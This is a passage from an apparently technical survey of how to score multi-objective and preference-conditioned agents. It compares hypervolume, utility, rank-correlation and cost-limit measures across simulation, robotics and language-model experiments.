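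This can change which of two policies scores higher. When only the responsive and fixed policies are compared, results on both objectives range from 0.2 to 0.9. The tenth-of-the-range rule puts the reference point at (0.13, 0.13), and the fixed policy scores higher, at 0.384 to the responsive policy's 0.343. Suppose the evaluator then adds a third policy, which finishes everything but never complies at one end of its sweep, and complies perfectly but finishes nothing at the other. The range becomes 0 to 1, and the reference point moves to (−0.1, −0.1). The responsive policy now scores 0.75 and the fixed policy 0.7225, although neither policy has changed.

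### The bias toward central regions

De las Heras Molins and colleagues describe hypervolume as biased toward central regions, where moving a point outward adds the most area. In the example, removing (0.7, 0.6) lowers the hypervolume by 0.12, while removing the most compliant result, (0.2, 0.9), lowers it by only 0.02. An operator running the agent near a production database might care more about losing the most compliant result. A developer who tunes the agent for hypervolume would have little reason to preserve the setting that produces it.

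Researchers disagree about the direction of this bias. Bringmann and Friedrich cite studies that found well-distributed points, a preference for outward-bulging parts of the front and a bias toward the ends. They also cite a proof that, as the number of points grows, the density of the highest-scoring set depends only on the front's slope. The reference point explains some of the disagreement. If it moves from (0, 0) to (−1, −1), removing the least compliant result, (0.9, 0.2), lowers the hypervolume by 0.24, while removing the central result, (0.7, 0.6), still lowers it by 0.12. Moving the reference point farther away can therefore turn a bias toward the center into a bias toward one or both ends.

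### Why researchers still use hypervolume

One set of results dominates another if, for every point in the other set, it has a point that is at least as good on every objective, and the two sets of undominated points differ. The dominating set always has the larger hypervolume, provided that the reference point is worse than all the results. Guerreiro and colleagues write that only scores based on hypervolume have this property. Improving an undominated result, or adding a new one, therefore always raises the score.

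But a larger hypervolume doesn't mean that a set dominates. With the reference point at (0, 0), the fixed policy scores higher than the responsive one but never reaches the responsive policy's 90% compliance. Zitzler, Thiele and colleagues (2002) prove in *Performance Assessment of Multiobjective Optimizers* that no score of a single set, and no finite combination of such scores, can establish in general whether one set is better than another in this sense. A larger hypervolume shows only that the other set isn't better, and the two sets may be good at different things.

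Comparing the two sets directly avoids this problem and needs no reference point. Zitzler and colleagues describe one such measure, the fraction of one set's points that the other set covers (matches or dominates). The fixed policy covers one of the responsive policy's four points, and the responsive policy doesn't cover the fixed policy's point, so neither set is better overall. Any reader can make this comparison if a paper publishes its points.

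Bringmann and Friedrich prove that if *n* points on a two-objective front have the largest possible hypervolume, every other point on the front exceeds at least one of them by at most a factor of 1 + *c*/*n* on both objectives, where *c* is a constant. No way of choosing the points makes the worst-case error shrink at a faster rate as *n* grows. This is another reason to choose points by maximizing hypervolume, but it doesn't make a measured hypervolume easy to interpret. In *Multiplicative Approximations, Optimal Hypervolume Distributions, and the Choice of the Reference Point*, Friedrich, Neumann and Thyssen note that a given hypervolume doesn't by itself show how well a set of points approximates the front. *PRISM* (2026) adds that hypervolume has no direct link to the value a user gets.

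### Many objectives

With two objectives, computing hypervolume takes only a sort and a sum. Friedrich and colleagues cite algorithms whose running time for *n* points grows as *n* log *n* with three objectives, and as *n* to the power (*d* + 2)/3 with *d* objectives when *d* is 7 or more. Zhong and colleagues tested a language model with ten objectives at 715 settings, for which the formula gives 715⁴, or about 260 billion steps before constant factors, compared with several thousand for three objectives. Unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt, no exact algorithm runs in time that grows only polynomially with the number of objectives. Evaluators can instead estimate hypervolume by drawing random points in a box and counting the share that the set dominates.

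For an agent with two or three objectives, computing the score takes almost no compute compared with running the agent. With many objectives, the greater problem is that the scores become hard to interpret. In the ten-objective test, Zhong and colleagues' method scored 0.12 and parameter averaging scored 0.01, which they describe as an order-of-magnitude improvement. But a ten-dimensional box has twelve times the volume of another if each side is 28% longer. Their method's lead with three objectives, 0.50 to 0.29, corresponds to sides about 20% longer. Most of the apparent growth in the method's advantage from three to ten objectives could therefore come from the number of dimensions.

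### Scores for spacing and closeness to the front

Sparsity measures how large the gaps between neighbouring results are. A low value means the operator can choose between closely spaced compromises. *Preference-Guided Cooperation in Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the common definition, which sorts the *N* results on each objective separately, squares the gaps between neighbours, sums the squares over all objectives and divides by *N* − 1. In the example, the task gaps are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.2 and the compliance gaps are 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1, so sparsity is (0.17 + 0.21)/3, or about 0.13.

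Other papers use the same name for different formulas. Zhong and colleagues also divide by the number of objectives, which would give 0.06 here. *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) averages the straight-line distances without squaring them, which would give 0.34.

Sparsity wrongly gives an excellent (low) score to a policy that barely responds to its setting, because the policy's results lie close together. *LEMUR* (2026) warns about this case and recommends reading sparsity alongside hypervolume. Sparsity can also penalise a better curve. In one of Zhong and colleagues' experiments, their method had a hypervolume of 840 against 519 for parameter averaging, but its sparsity was six times as high. A likely reason is that its results covered a wider range with the same number of settings. Sparsity is also undefined for a single point, because the formula divides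 by zero.

*Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Objective Multi-Echelon Supply Chain Optimisation* (2025) notes that both scores also depend on the number of settings tested. If an evaluator tests the responsive policy at three more settings and gets results halfway between the existing ones, sparsity falls from 0.127 to 0.032 and hypervolume rises from 0.56 to 0.60, although the policy is the same.

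Spacing measures how even the gaps are. For each result, the evaluator finds the distance *d*ᵢ to its nearest neighbour, then takes the standard deviation of these distances:

spacing = √(average of (*d*ᵢ − mean distance)²).

The four example points have nearest-neighbour distances of 0.22, 0.22, 0.36 and 0.45, so their spacing is about 0.10. A spacing of zero means all the distances are equal, but this isn't always a good sign. Any two points have a spacing of zero, however far apart they are, and so do four points in two equally tight pairs.

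The number of non-dominated points is the number of results that no other result in the sweep dominates. It indicates how many useful options an operator has. The responsive policy has four and the fixed policy has one. However, the count doesn't measure how good the options are. A policy with results (0.1, 0.4), (0.2, 0.3), (0.3, 0.2) and (0.4, 0.1) also has four, even though the fixed policy's single result dominates all of them.

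If the true Pareto front is known, an evaluator can measure how close the results come to it. Zitzler and colleagues describe a score that takes each result's distance to the nearest point on the front and averages these distances:

distance = (1/*N*) × sum over results of (distance to the nearest point on the front).

The distance from the results to the front is zero when every result lies on the front, even if all the results are at the same spot. A fixed policy that always scores (0.75, 0.75) therefore gets a perfect score if that point is on the front. Friedrich and colleagues measure from the front to the results, so their score also reflects how well the results cover the front. Their score is the smallest factor δ such that, for every point on the front, some result multiplied by δ at least matches that point on all objectives.

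Both measures require the true front, which Zhong and colleagues consider impossible to find for most language models. As a substitute, they used 11 separately trained models, one per setting. The single tunable model did better than these models, although researchers commonly treat such models as an upper bound.

### Scores that use the weights

Expected utility measures how well a set of results could serve operators with different priorities. For each weight *w*, the evaluator finds the result in the set with the highest weighted sum, then averages these highest values over the weights:

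expected utility = average over *w* of max [(1 − *w*) × task + *w* × compliance].

The maximum is taken over the whole set of results, regardless of which setting produced each one. De las Heras Molins and colleagues object that this assumes a perfectly rational agent, one that always delivers the best of its results for the stated weight. A trained policy may deliver a worse result than that.

Mean inner product instead uses the result that the policy actually delivered at each weight. If *s*(*w*) is the weighted return at setting *w*,

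*s*(*w*) = (1 − *w*) × task at *w* + *w* × compliance at *w*,

then the mean inner product is the average of *s*(*w*) over all tested weights. Lee and colleagues also report the worst-served return, which is the lowest *s*(*w*) in the sweep, and the preference gap, which is the highest *s*(*w*) minus the lowest. The worst-served return shows how badly the policy can serve an operator, and the preference gap shows how unequally it serves different operators.

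The table gives these scores for the responsive policy, the version with reversed labels and the fixed policy, at weights 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8.

| | Responsive | Reversed | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypervolume from (0, 0) | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.5625 |
| Expected utility | 0.705 | 0.705 | 0.75 |
| Mean inner product | 0.705 | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| Worst-served return | 0.64 | 0.34 | 0.75 |
| Preference gap | 0.12 | 0.30 | 0 |

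Reversing the labels leaves expected utility unchanged but lowers the mean inner product by a third. The difference between the two scores, 0.235, is the average return that operators lose because the policy delivers the wrong result from among those it can produce. Evaluators can compute this difference from any labelled sweep if they use the same weights for both scores.

However, the fixed policy scores best on every row, including the three that use the delivered results. Zhong and colleagues present the inner product as a measure of how well solutions correspond to preferences, but a policy that ignores the preference can still score well on it by being good at everything. Lee and colleagues similarly warn that the preference gap can be small either because a policy serves all weights evenly or because it ignores them. They recommend reading the gap together with the worst-served return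 and the curve itself, though only the curve would expose the fixed policy here.

These scores need no reference point, but they depend on the choice of weights. If the evaluator adds weights of 0 and 1 to the other four, the responsive policy's expected utility rises to 0.77, while the fixed policy's stays at 0.75. The scale of the rewards also matters because the scores add objectives together. If one reward model's outputs vary ten times as much as another's, it can dominate the average.

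The names also cause confusion. Both *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* and *On Preference Coverage Collapse from Hindsight Relabeling in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) define "expected utility" using the return of the policy conditioned on each weight, with no maximum over the set. Lee and colleagues call this inner product. Under that definition, the reversed policy would have an expected utility of 0.47 instead of 0.705, so a reader has to check the formula before comparing two papers.

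Lee and colleagues' results on summarising Reddit posts show how much the choice of score can matter. The two objectives were summary quality and faithfulness to the post. The figures are averages over five training runs, and MAESTRO is their own method.

| Method | Hypervolume | Mean inner product | Worst-served return | Preference gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAESTRO | 1.478 | 0.604 | −0.282 | 2.153 |
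| Bone Soups | 1.470 | 0.645 | −0.184 | 2.256 |
| Rewards-in-Context | 1.321 | 0.331 | −0.244 | 1.324 |
| Rewarded Soups | 0.923 | 0.329 | −0.274 | 1.958 |
| Panacea | 0.790 | 0.670 | −0.618 | 3.139 |

A different method does best on each score. Panacea has the lowest hypervolume but the highest mean inner product, because its weighted return ranges from −0.62 at its worst setting to about 2.52 at its best, and the high returns outweigh the low ones in the average. Rewards-in-Context has the smallest gap but a mean inner product about half Panacea's, so it serves operators evenly but not especially well. MAESTRO leads Bone Soups in hypervolume by only 0.008, while the standard deviation between MAESTRO's runs is 0.111, so the two are effectively tied. Lee and colleagues found that the two reward models score responses almost independently, which leaves little tradeoff to measure. On their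 harmlessness and helpfulness task, by contrast, MAESTRO was best on all four scores.

### Choosing and reporting a score

Since no score covers everything an operator needs to know, the choice depends on the question.

| Question | Score |
|---|---|
| Are the results good and varied overall? | Hypervolume |
| Is one policy's set of results better than another's? | Direct dominance comparison |
| How many compromises are there, and how far apart? | Number of non-dominated points, sparsity and spacing |
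| How close are the results to the best possible? | Distance to a known front, or comparison with separately trained models |
| How well could operators do if they always picked the best result for their weight? | Expected utility |
| How well do operators do with the result they are given? | Mean inner product |
| How badly does the policy serve any one weight? | Worst-served return |
| How unequal is the service across weights? | Preference gap |

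None of these scores measures whether compliance rises with the control weight. Testing that requires a measure that pairs each setting with its result, such as rank correlation. For the software agent, a reasonable minimum is to report hypervolume for the overall quality of the results, the mean inner product and worst-served return for what operators receive, and a plot of compliance against the control weight.

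Two hypervolumes are comparable only if they come from the same tasks and scorers and use the same units, normalization bounds and reference point. A paper should therefore state all of these and, if it derived the bounds from the data, name the policies that determined them. It should also list the settings and the number of runs at each, because the score can rise with more settings or with random error, which tends to put lucky results on the curve. Some tests on new environments use ratios of hypervolumes, which need the same information. Publishing every result with its setting is better still, because readers can then recompute the score with another reference point and check whether the ranking changes.

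## Simulation experiments on whether behaviour follows the setting

In a simulator, an evaluator can run an agent thousands of times at each setting and count its rewards and violations exactly. Such experiments have found agents that score well on quality but whose behaviour doesn't change with the setting, and agents that follow the setting on one objective while moving in the wrong direction on another.

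### Agents in three games

De las Heras Molins and colleagues compared three agents in Tetris, in a version of Snake with many snakes on one board, and in a battle-arena game in which two teams of five try to destroy each other's base. They split each game's reward into three objectives. In Snake, an agent gained 0.1 for eating food and 0.01 for eating another snake's remains, and lost 1 for a fatal collision.

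Of the three agents compared, only MOPPO received the weights on the three objectives as an input. The second agent trained on the same changing weights but couldn't see them. The third, trained with the common algorithm PPO, had a single reward with no adjustable weights. Only MOPPO could respond to an operator, so a score that measures controllability should rate it clearly higher than the other two. The researchers trained 30 copies of each agent per game from different random seeds, selected the best runs by game performance and total reward, and tested them in 30 batches of episodes. For MOPPO, each batch used a different set of weights, evenly spaced over the possible combinations.

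| Game | Hypervolume: MOPPO | Weights hidden | PPO | Expected utility: MOPPO | Weights hidden | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battle arena | 0.365 | 0.345 | 1.330 | 1.69 | 1.65 | 2.31 |
| Snake | 1.021 | 0.310 | 1.168 | 1.97 | 1.76 | 1.99 |
| Tetris | 0.428 | 0.118 | 0.127 | 5.82 | 5.71 | 5.68 |

PPO scored highest on both measures in the battle arena and in Snake, although operators could not change its behaviour. MOPPO scored highest on both measures only in Tetris, where its lead in expected utility was about 0.1, with standard deviations of nearly 4.

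PPO's higher hypervolume in the battle arena did reflect better play. With the normalization and reference point described earlier, the largest possible value was 1.1³, or 1.331, so PPO's 1.330 means that it came close to the best result of any agent on all three objectives at once.

Sparsity did separate MOPPO from the other two in every game, but it rated MOPPO worst, because its results were more spread out.

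### Rank correlation

To measure controllability directly, de las Heras Molins and colleagues use rank correlation, which compares the order of the settings with the order of the results. Suppose an evaluator tests *n* settings and ranks them from lowest to highest, then ranks the compliance results in the same way. If *d* is the difference between a setting's rank and its result's rank, and there are no ties, Spearman's correlation is

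ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of *d*²) / (*n*(*n*² − 1)).

Kendall's correlation looks at every pair of settings and asks whether the higher setting had the higher result:

τ = (pairs in the right order − pairs in the wrong order) / (all pairs).

Spearman's ρ and Kendall's τ are both 1 if compliance always rises with the setting, −1 if it always falls, and near 0 if it has no consistent direction. In the software agent's first sweep, compliance was 60, 75, 70, 88 and 97 at five rising settings. The second and third results are in the wrong order, so ρ is 0.9 and τ is 0.8.

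The researchers computed Spearman's correlation separately for each of MOPPO's objectives. They didn't report it for the two agents that can't see the weights, because it would be meaningless for them.

| Game | Strongest response | Middle | Weakest response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tetris | Clearing several lines at once, 0.874 | Dropping pieces quickly, 0.733 | Rotating pieces, 0.695 |
| Battle arena | Gaining experience, 0.737 | Avoiding death, 0.520 | Destroying towers, 0.056 |
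| Snake | Avoiding death, 0.959 | Eating food, −0.160 | Eating remains, −0.655 |

MOPPO's behaviour followed its weights in Tetris. In the battle arena, changing the weight on towers made almost no consistent difference. In Snake, the agent responded almost perfectly to the weight on survival but tended to eat fewer remains when the weight on eating them was higher. This inverse relationship was statistically significant (p < 0.001), but the one for food was not.

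The researchers suspect a problem with the reward design in Snake. At equal weights, the reward for eating remains is a tenth of the reward for eating food and a hundredth of the penalty for dying, so getting it right added little to the total reward during training. A high weight on survival might also increase the amount of remains eaten more than a high weight on remains does, because a snake that avoids collisions lives longer and comes across more of them.

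The test design could also explain the inversion, because the other two weights changed in different proportions across these 30 combinations, which can produce an inversion even in a perfect policy. Repeating the Snake test with the weights on food and survival in a fixed ratio would show how much of the inversion is due to a training failure. The researchers used 30 training seeds but kept only the best runs, so the correlations don't show how much controllability varies between training runs.

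The researchers also changed the weights in the middle of a Tetris game. For the first 500 steps, the agent had equal weights on dropping pieces quickly and clearing lines, and none on rotation. They then put full weight on rotation, and after a short delay the agent rotated pieces much more often. They attribute the delay to a memory layer in the network. The length of this delay matters to an operator who raises the control weight during a session, but a sweep with one fixed setting per run can't measure it.

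### What a high correlation can hide

Because rank correlation discards the size of each change, it can give the same score to a harmless reversal and a dangerous one. Suppose an evaluator tests three software agents at 11 settings, with these numbers of compliant runs out of 100:

| Setting | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
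| Agent A | 40 | 45 | 50 | 55 | 60 | 65 | 70 | 76 | 75 | 85 | 92 |
| Agent B | 40 | 42 | 44 | 46 | 48 | 50 | 52 | 90 | 54 | 92 | 94 |
| Agent C | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 | 95 |

Agents A and B each have one neighbouring pair of settings in the wrong order, 0.7 and 0.8. Both therefore have a Spearman correlation of 1 − 12/1,320, or 0.991, and a Kendall correlation of (54 − 1)/55, or 0.964. But agent A has one fewer compliant run at 0.8 than at 0.7, which could easily be chance, while agent B has 36 fewer.

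Agent C never moves the wrong way, but its Spearman correlation is only 0.50 because of the ties. Ranking the agents by correlation would put agent B well ahead of it.

De las Heras Molins and colleagues recommend Kendall's correlation when results are expected only to rise with the weight, and Spearman's when they should also be roughly proportional to it. Spearman's penalises a swap between distant settings more than one between neighbours, but it uses only ranks, so it can't establish proportionality. Here it also fails to separate A from B, as Kendall's does. A finer sweep doesn't help, because with 101 settings and one neighbouring pair reversed, Spearman's correlation would be 0.99999.

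Four simple figures describe what the correlation leaves out:

| | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spearman's correlation | 0.991 | 0.991 | 0.50 |
| Kendall's correlation (adjusted for ties) | 0.964 | 0.964 | 0.43 |
| Largest reversal | 1 | 36 | 0 |
| Longest plateau (results within 2 of each other) | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Range spanned | 52 | 54 | 25 |
| Biggest upward jump between neighbours | 10 | 38 | 25 |

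The largest reversal is the greatest fall in compliance from any setting to any higher one, including settings that aren't neighbours, because several small falls can add up. The longest plateau shows how far an operator can turn the control without any effect, and the range spanned shows the total change the control can produce. A big jump means that a small adjustment may have a large effect and that the operator can't get results in between. Stating where the reversal and the jump occur is also useful, since a fall between 0.7 and 0.8 matters more if operators mostly use those settings.

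### Other scores for following the setting

Some researchers use cosine similarity instead, which measures the angle between the weights and the results. If the weights on task success and compliance are (*w*₁, *w*₂) and the results are (*v*₁, *v*₂), it equals

(*w*₁*v*₁ + *w*₂*v*₂) / (length of *w* × length of *v*).

The cosine similarity between the weights and the results is 1 when the two are in the same proportions. De las Heras Molins and colleagues object that it doesn't show the direction of an error. With equal weights, results of (0.8, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.8) both score 0.95, although one agent neglects compliance and the other neglects its tasks.

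A more serious weakness of cosine similarity is that an agent can score well without responding to the weight at all. The fixed policy that always produces (0.75, 0.75) averages 0.92 at weights of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, compared with 0.996 for the responsive policy and 0.68 for the version with reversed labels. The same thing happened in the games, where MOPPO and PPO tied at 0.783 in Snake and MOPPO led by only 0.848 to 0.788 in the battle arena. Cosine similarity also treats the weight as a requested share of the results. If the weight is instead an exchange rate, an agent that correctly catches only fish at equal weights scores just 0.71.

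In *GraphAllocBench*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) propose an ordering score based on Spearman's correlation. Their benchmark has 19 problems in which an agent acts as a city planner and assigns resources such as water and labour to competing demands. They raise the weight on one objective from 0 to 1, choose the other weights at random, and repeat this for every objective. They rescale each correlation to lie between 0 and 1 and average them all.

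On this scale, an agent with no consistent response to the setting scores about 0.5, so a middling score is a poor one. Jiang and colleagues compared a plain neural network with one designed for graphs on their largest problems, which had 100 demands and 100 resources. On one of these, the graph network raised hypervolume from 7.9 million to 33.7 million, but its ordering score was 0.54, compared with 0.82 for the plain network. These scores correspond to average Spearman correlations of 0.08 and 0.64, so the graph network produced much better results, but its behaviour barely followed the setting. The other two large problems showed the same pattern to a lesser degree.

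The two scores also ranked two methods differently on a smaller problem. The Pareto Set Learning method had a slightly higher hypervolume than the benchmark's own baseline (0.924 against 0.898) but a lower ordering score (0.647 against 0.916). The hypervolume difference may be due to chance, since there were five training seeds and Pareto Set Learning's hypervolume had a standard deviation of 0.099. The difference in ordering score is several times its standard deviation.

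The published algorithm compares the sequence of results with a sorted copy of that sequence, not with the weights. A sequence that never falls is identical to its sorted copy, so agent C above would score a perfect 1. Correlating its results with the settings and then rescaling would give 0.75. Not penalising plateaus is reasonable, since a perfect policy can have them, but it means that a perfect ordering score doesn't show that the control has much effect.

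Averaging correlations over objectives hides how the agent responds to each weight. In Snake, MOPPO responded strongly to one weight and inversely to another, but its three correlations average 0.05, which would suggest that it ignores its weights. For the software agent, an average over compliance and task success could look acceptable even if only task success followed the setting.

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *One Policy, Many Styles*, report each objective separately. They trained simulated humanoid robots to walk with adjustable weights on energy use, arm swing, foot height, step width and smoothness. In each sweep, they raised one weight from 0.05 to 0.95 in 15 steps and divided the remainder equally among the others, which avoids the ambiguity in the Snake result. The theoretical guarantee still doesn't fully apply, because the reward for walking in the right direction keeps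 a fixed weight and so acts like the fixed regularizer discussed earlier.

One measure in these experiments is rank accuracy, the share of pairs of settings for which the behaviour came out in the right order. Guessing gives 0.5. A training method that keeps a separate estimate for each objective and combines them late averaged 0.811, but its accuracy ranged from 0.981 for foot height to 0.532 for smoothness. The smoothness control was close to useless, changing smoothness by less than 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1 over the whole sweep. Controls also lost much of their effect early. For energy use, the curves for all four training methods had converged by a weight of about 0.4.

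Huang and colleagues also measure how steeply each objective responds to its own weight and how much the others move at the same time. They describe the steepness as an average slope over the sweep. But the steps are equal, so the intermediate results cancel and the average depends only on the results at the two ends. Agent B, with its fall of 36, would have a slightly better slope than agent A. The slope therefore measures range and does not detect reversals.

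Leakage, the movement of other objectives, is more informative. Under the simplest training method, which adds up the weighted rewards at the start, raising the weight on energy moved the other four objectives by 0.441 per unit of weight on average, and energy by only 0.295. Some movement comes with any tradeoff, since one weight can rise only if others fall. But an operator who wants a robot to save energy may not expect its gait to change more than its energy use.

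The same paper also uses hypervolume as evidence of control, but a policy can have a high hypervolume without responding to the weights. Huang and colleagues calculate that an unresponsive policy scoring about 0.5 on all five objectives would have a hypervolume of about 0.03. Their methods scored between 0.10 and 0.32, and they conclude that all of them respond to the weights. However, an unresponsive policy that scored 0.8 on every objective would have a hypervolume of 0.33, higher than any of their methods. The rank accuracies are much better evidence for their conclusion.

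### Cost limits in the first experiments

An agent that exceeds its cost limit has failed at that setting, even if its rank correlation is 1. Tests of cost limits therefore compare the actual cost with the requested cost.

In *Constrained Decision Transformer for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Liu, Guo and colleagues trained such an agent entirely from recorded runs. The network receives a target reward, a permitted cost and the recent history, and it learns to predict what the recorded agent did next in runs with those totals. During a run, the program subtracts each reward and cost as it occurs, so the limit the network receives is the cost still permitted. In their tests, simulated robots earned reward for running fast or in a circle. They incurred cost for leaving a safe area or, in the running tasks, for exceeding a speed limit.

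Giving the network the cost limit as an input wasn't enough to keep it within that limit. With a limit of 10, a plain version of the network averaged more than four times the permitted cost across five tasks, and nearly 12 times in one of them. The full method stayed within the limit on all five, with costs between 45% and 88% of it.

Much of the difference came from the handling of impossible requests. If an operator asks for more reward than any recorded run achieved at the permitted cost, the agent must miss the reward target or exceed the cost limit. Liu and colleagues added training examples that paired such requests with the best run within the limit, which taught the agent to give up reward first. Without these examples, average cost was 54% over the limit. When they fixed the limit and kept raising the target reward, the agent trained without the examples eventually exceeded the limit,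 while the reward of the agent trained with them levelled off. The software agent could face the same conflict if its operator sets a strict limit and an unrealistic deadline.

The next experiment varied the cost limit without retraining the agent. Within the range of costs in the recorded runs, the actual cost rose with the limit and stayed below it. Above that range, the actual cost levelled off. A simpler agent, which imitated the recorded runs and took the limit as an extra input, adapted somewhat within the range but not beyond it, where its cost rose sharply in one task and its reward dropped in the others.

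Levelling off is the safer way to fail, since the agent just leaves some of its allowance unused. But this test covered extrapolation only to looser limits. After an incident, an operator is more likely to want a limit stricter than any in the training data.

### Limits between and beyond those in training

Yao and colleagues tested both interpolation and extrapolation with their method, constraint-conditioned policy optimization (CCPO). CCPO collected data at limits of 20, 40 and 60, learned to predict reward and cost as functions of the limit, and used those predictions to train the policy at other limits too. They tested the policy at every multiple of 5 from 10 to 70, which includes limits between those used for data collection, such as 25 and 50, and limits outside that range (10, 15, 65 and 70).

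The experiments compared CCPO with agents that simply took the limit as an input, and with averages of the actions of separate policies trained for the two nearest limits. The table gives the average amount by which cost exceeded the limit, only for limits not used for data collection. Each figure covers five training seeds and 50 episodes.

| Task | CCPO | Limit as an input (SAC) | Blended policies (TRPO) |
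|---|---|---|---|
| Ball, circle | 0.83 | 6.29 | 5.59 |
| Car, circle | 1.49 | 12.74 | 9.14 |
| Drone, circle | 0.47 | 14.97 | 7.23 |
| Drone, run | 0.33 | 9.96 | 60.39 |
| Four-legged robot, run | 3.25 | 7.76 | 0.03 |

CCPO had the smallest excess on four of the five tasks. On the fifth, the blend was safer than CCPO but earned about 8% less reward. The blend's failure with the running drone fits the earlier point that mixing two competent policies carries no guarantee. Its excess was 60.39 at new limits and 47.97 across all limits, so it did worse at the limits where it had to mix the policies.

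Training at more limits helped only partly. With six limits instead of three, the blend's average excess across the first four tasks fell from 16.72 to 12.49, but on the car task it rose from 7.84 to 11.90. CCPO's average with three limits was 0.69.

These averages combine interpolation with extrapolation, which makes them hard to apply to a particular limit. An excess of 3.25 is about 5% of a limit of 70 but about a third of a limit of 10. Yao and colleagues prove a bound on CCPO's excess that shrinks as the number of training limits grows, but it assumes evenly spaced limits and applies only between the lowest and highest, so it doesn't cover limits of 10 or 15.

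A small excess also does not show that an agent follows its setting. An agent that always incurred a cost of 10 would have no excess at any of the tested limits, but the operator would gain nothing by loosening the limit. Evaluators therefore need to report the actual cost and the reward at each limit, as well as the excess. Yao and colleagues plot both, and CCPO's curves change smoothly with the limit.

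### Averages over several limits

*Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Bai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces RCDT, an extension of the Constrained Decision Transformer. RCDT adds a penalty on predicted cost, gives more weight to recorded runs with high reward and low cost, and favours actions with high predicted reward. Bai, Zhang and colleagues trained one policy per dataset and tested it at three cost limits, either 20, 40 and 80 or 10, 20 and 40, with five training seeds.

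The table shows average cost as a fraction of the limit, and average reward on a scale set by the recorded runs.

| Group of tasks | Cost: earlier method | Cost: RCDT | Reward: earlier method | Reward: RCDT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Gym (navigation and movement) | 1.09 | 0.95 | 0.55 | 0.59 |
| Bullet Safety Gym (robot movement) | 0.77 | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| MetaDrive (driving) | 0.95 | 0.71 | 0.40 | 0.69 |

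RCDT improved both figures in every group, but it still exceeded the limit on 5 of the 34 tasks, compared with 11 for the earlier method. Its worst result was 2.46 times the limit, on a task where a car drives in a circle.

Bai and colleagues report only averages across the three limits, so their results are weak evidence of whether the agent follows its setting. Suppose an agent ignores the limit and always incurs a cost of 34. At limits of 20, 40 and 80, its cost is 1.70, 0.85 and 0.43 times the limit. The average is 0.99, which counts as safe by their criterion, even though the agent exceeds the strictest limit by 70%. Publishing the three costs would show whether this happened.

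Their theory does help explain when a cost limit is likely to work. For an idealised version of the earlier method, with unlimited data, they bound the gap between requested and actual results by a constant times

ε × (1/α + 2) × *H*².

Here ε is the chance that a step in the environment turns out differently from expected, *H* is the number of steps in a run, and α is the smallest probability, over starting situations, that a recorded run has exactly the requested reward and cost. If α falls from 10% to 1%, the bound becomes 8.5 times looser. As stated, the cost inequality limits only how far actual cost can fall below the request, which is harmless. But the proof uses absolute differences, so it appears to limit overshooting as well.

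An experiment with fewer recorded runs is broadly consistent with this. For one running robot, Bai and colleagues removed the 40% of runs with the highest reward. The earlier method's average cost rose from 0.04 to 1.64 times the limit, and RCDT's rose from 0.08 to 0.75. For another robot, the same change barely affected either method, so the effect depends on the task. A developer who trains the agent from logs should therefore check how many recorded runs both finished the task and stayed within the strictest limit users can set, and should test that limit the most if there are very few.

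## Sweeps of the preference weight in language and image models

Researchers use learned scorers to measure the harmfulness of a chat model's answers, because it can't be counted directly the way a simulator counts an agent's collisions. In sweeps published in 2025 and 2026, most methods put the settings in nearly the right order. They differ much more in the quality of the results at intermediate settings.

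### Running a sweep on a chat model

The evaluator chooses a list of prompts not used in training. The model answers all of them with a weight of 0 on harmlessness and 1 on helpfulness, then with 0.1 and 0.9, and so on up to 1 and 0. One reward model scores each answer for harmlessness and another for helpfulness. Averaging over the prompts gives 11 pairs of scores, which the evaluator plots and labels with their weights. The prompts, the maximum answer length and the sampling method must stay the same throughout, because otherwise a difference between two points might not come from the weight.

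Harmlessness here means avoiding dangerous or unethical content. It overlaps with compliance but doesn't cover obeying a stop request or staying inside a folder. The scorers are also imperfect. The harmlessness and helpfulness scorers in *Bone Soups* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) were 74% and 73% accurate on human comparisons of answers. Averaging over many prompts reduces random scoring errors but not a consistent bias.

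### Counting pairs in the right order

To test whether behaviour follows the setting, Xie and colleagues compare every pair of settings. A pair counts as correct only if every objective's score changes in the same direction as its weight. With *N* settings, their controllability score is

*C* = (number of correct pairs) / (*N*(*N* − 1)/2).

The first sweep of the software agent had five settings, which make ten pairs. Finished tasks fell from 90 to 84, 70, 65 and 40, so every pair was in the right order. Compliant runs went from 60 to 75, 70, 88 and 97, so only the pair 0.25 and 0.5 was in the wrong order. The score is 9/10, or 0.9. Kendall's correlation for compliance was 0.8, because it subtracts the number of wrong pairs from the number of right ones before dividing by the total.

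*C* counts ties as failures, so an agent that always produces exactly the same result scores 0. This is an advantage over cosine similarity, which can give such an agent a high score. Like rank correlation, however, *C* does not measure how large a reversal is.

The score is also misleading with three objectives. Xie and colleagues test 66 combinations of three weights, with each weight varied in steps of 0.1. Of the 2,145 possible pairs, 660 have the same weight on one objective, and the formula counts such a pair as correct only if the two scores for that objective are exactly equal. Without exact ties, even an ideal policy couldn't score above 0.69.

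The table shows their results with two objectives, 11 settings and the language model Llama 2 7B. In the summarising task, the objectives were faithfulness to a Reddit post and a score for human preference.

| Method | Helpful–harmless: hypervolume | *C* | Undominated results | Summaries: hypervolume | *C* | Undominated results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bone Soups | 1.24 | 1.00 | 11 | 1.12 | 1.00 | 11 |
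| Multi-Objective Decoding | 1.08 | 1.00 | 11 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 11 |
| Rewarded Soups | 1.06 | 0.84 | 11 | 0.61 | 1.00 | 11 |
| Rewards-in-Context | 0.45 | 0.85 | 8 | 1.23 | 0.82 | 6 |

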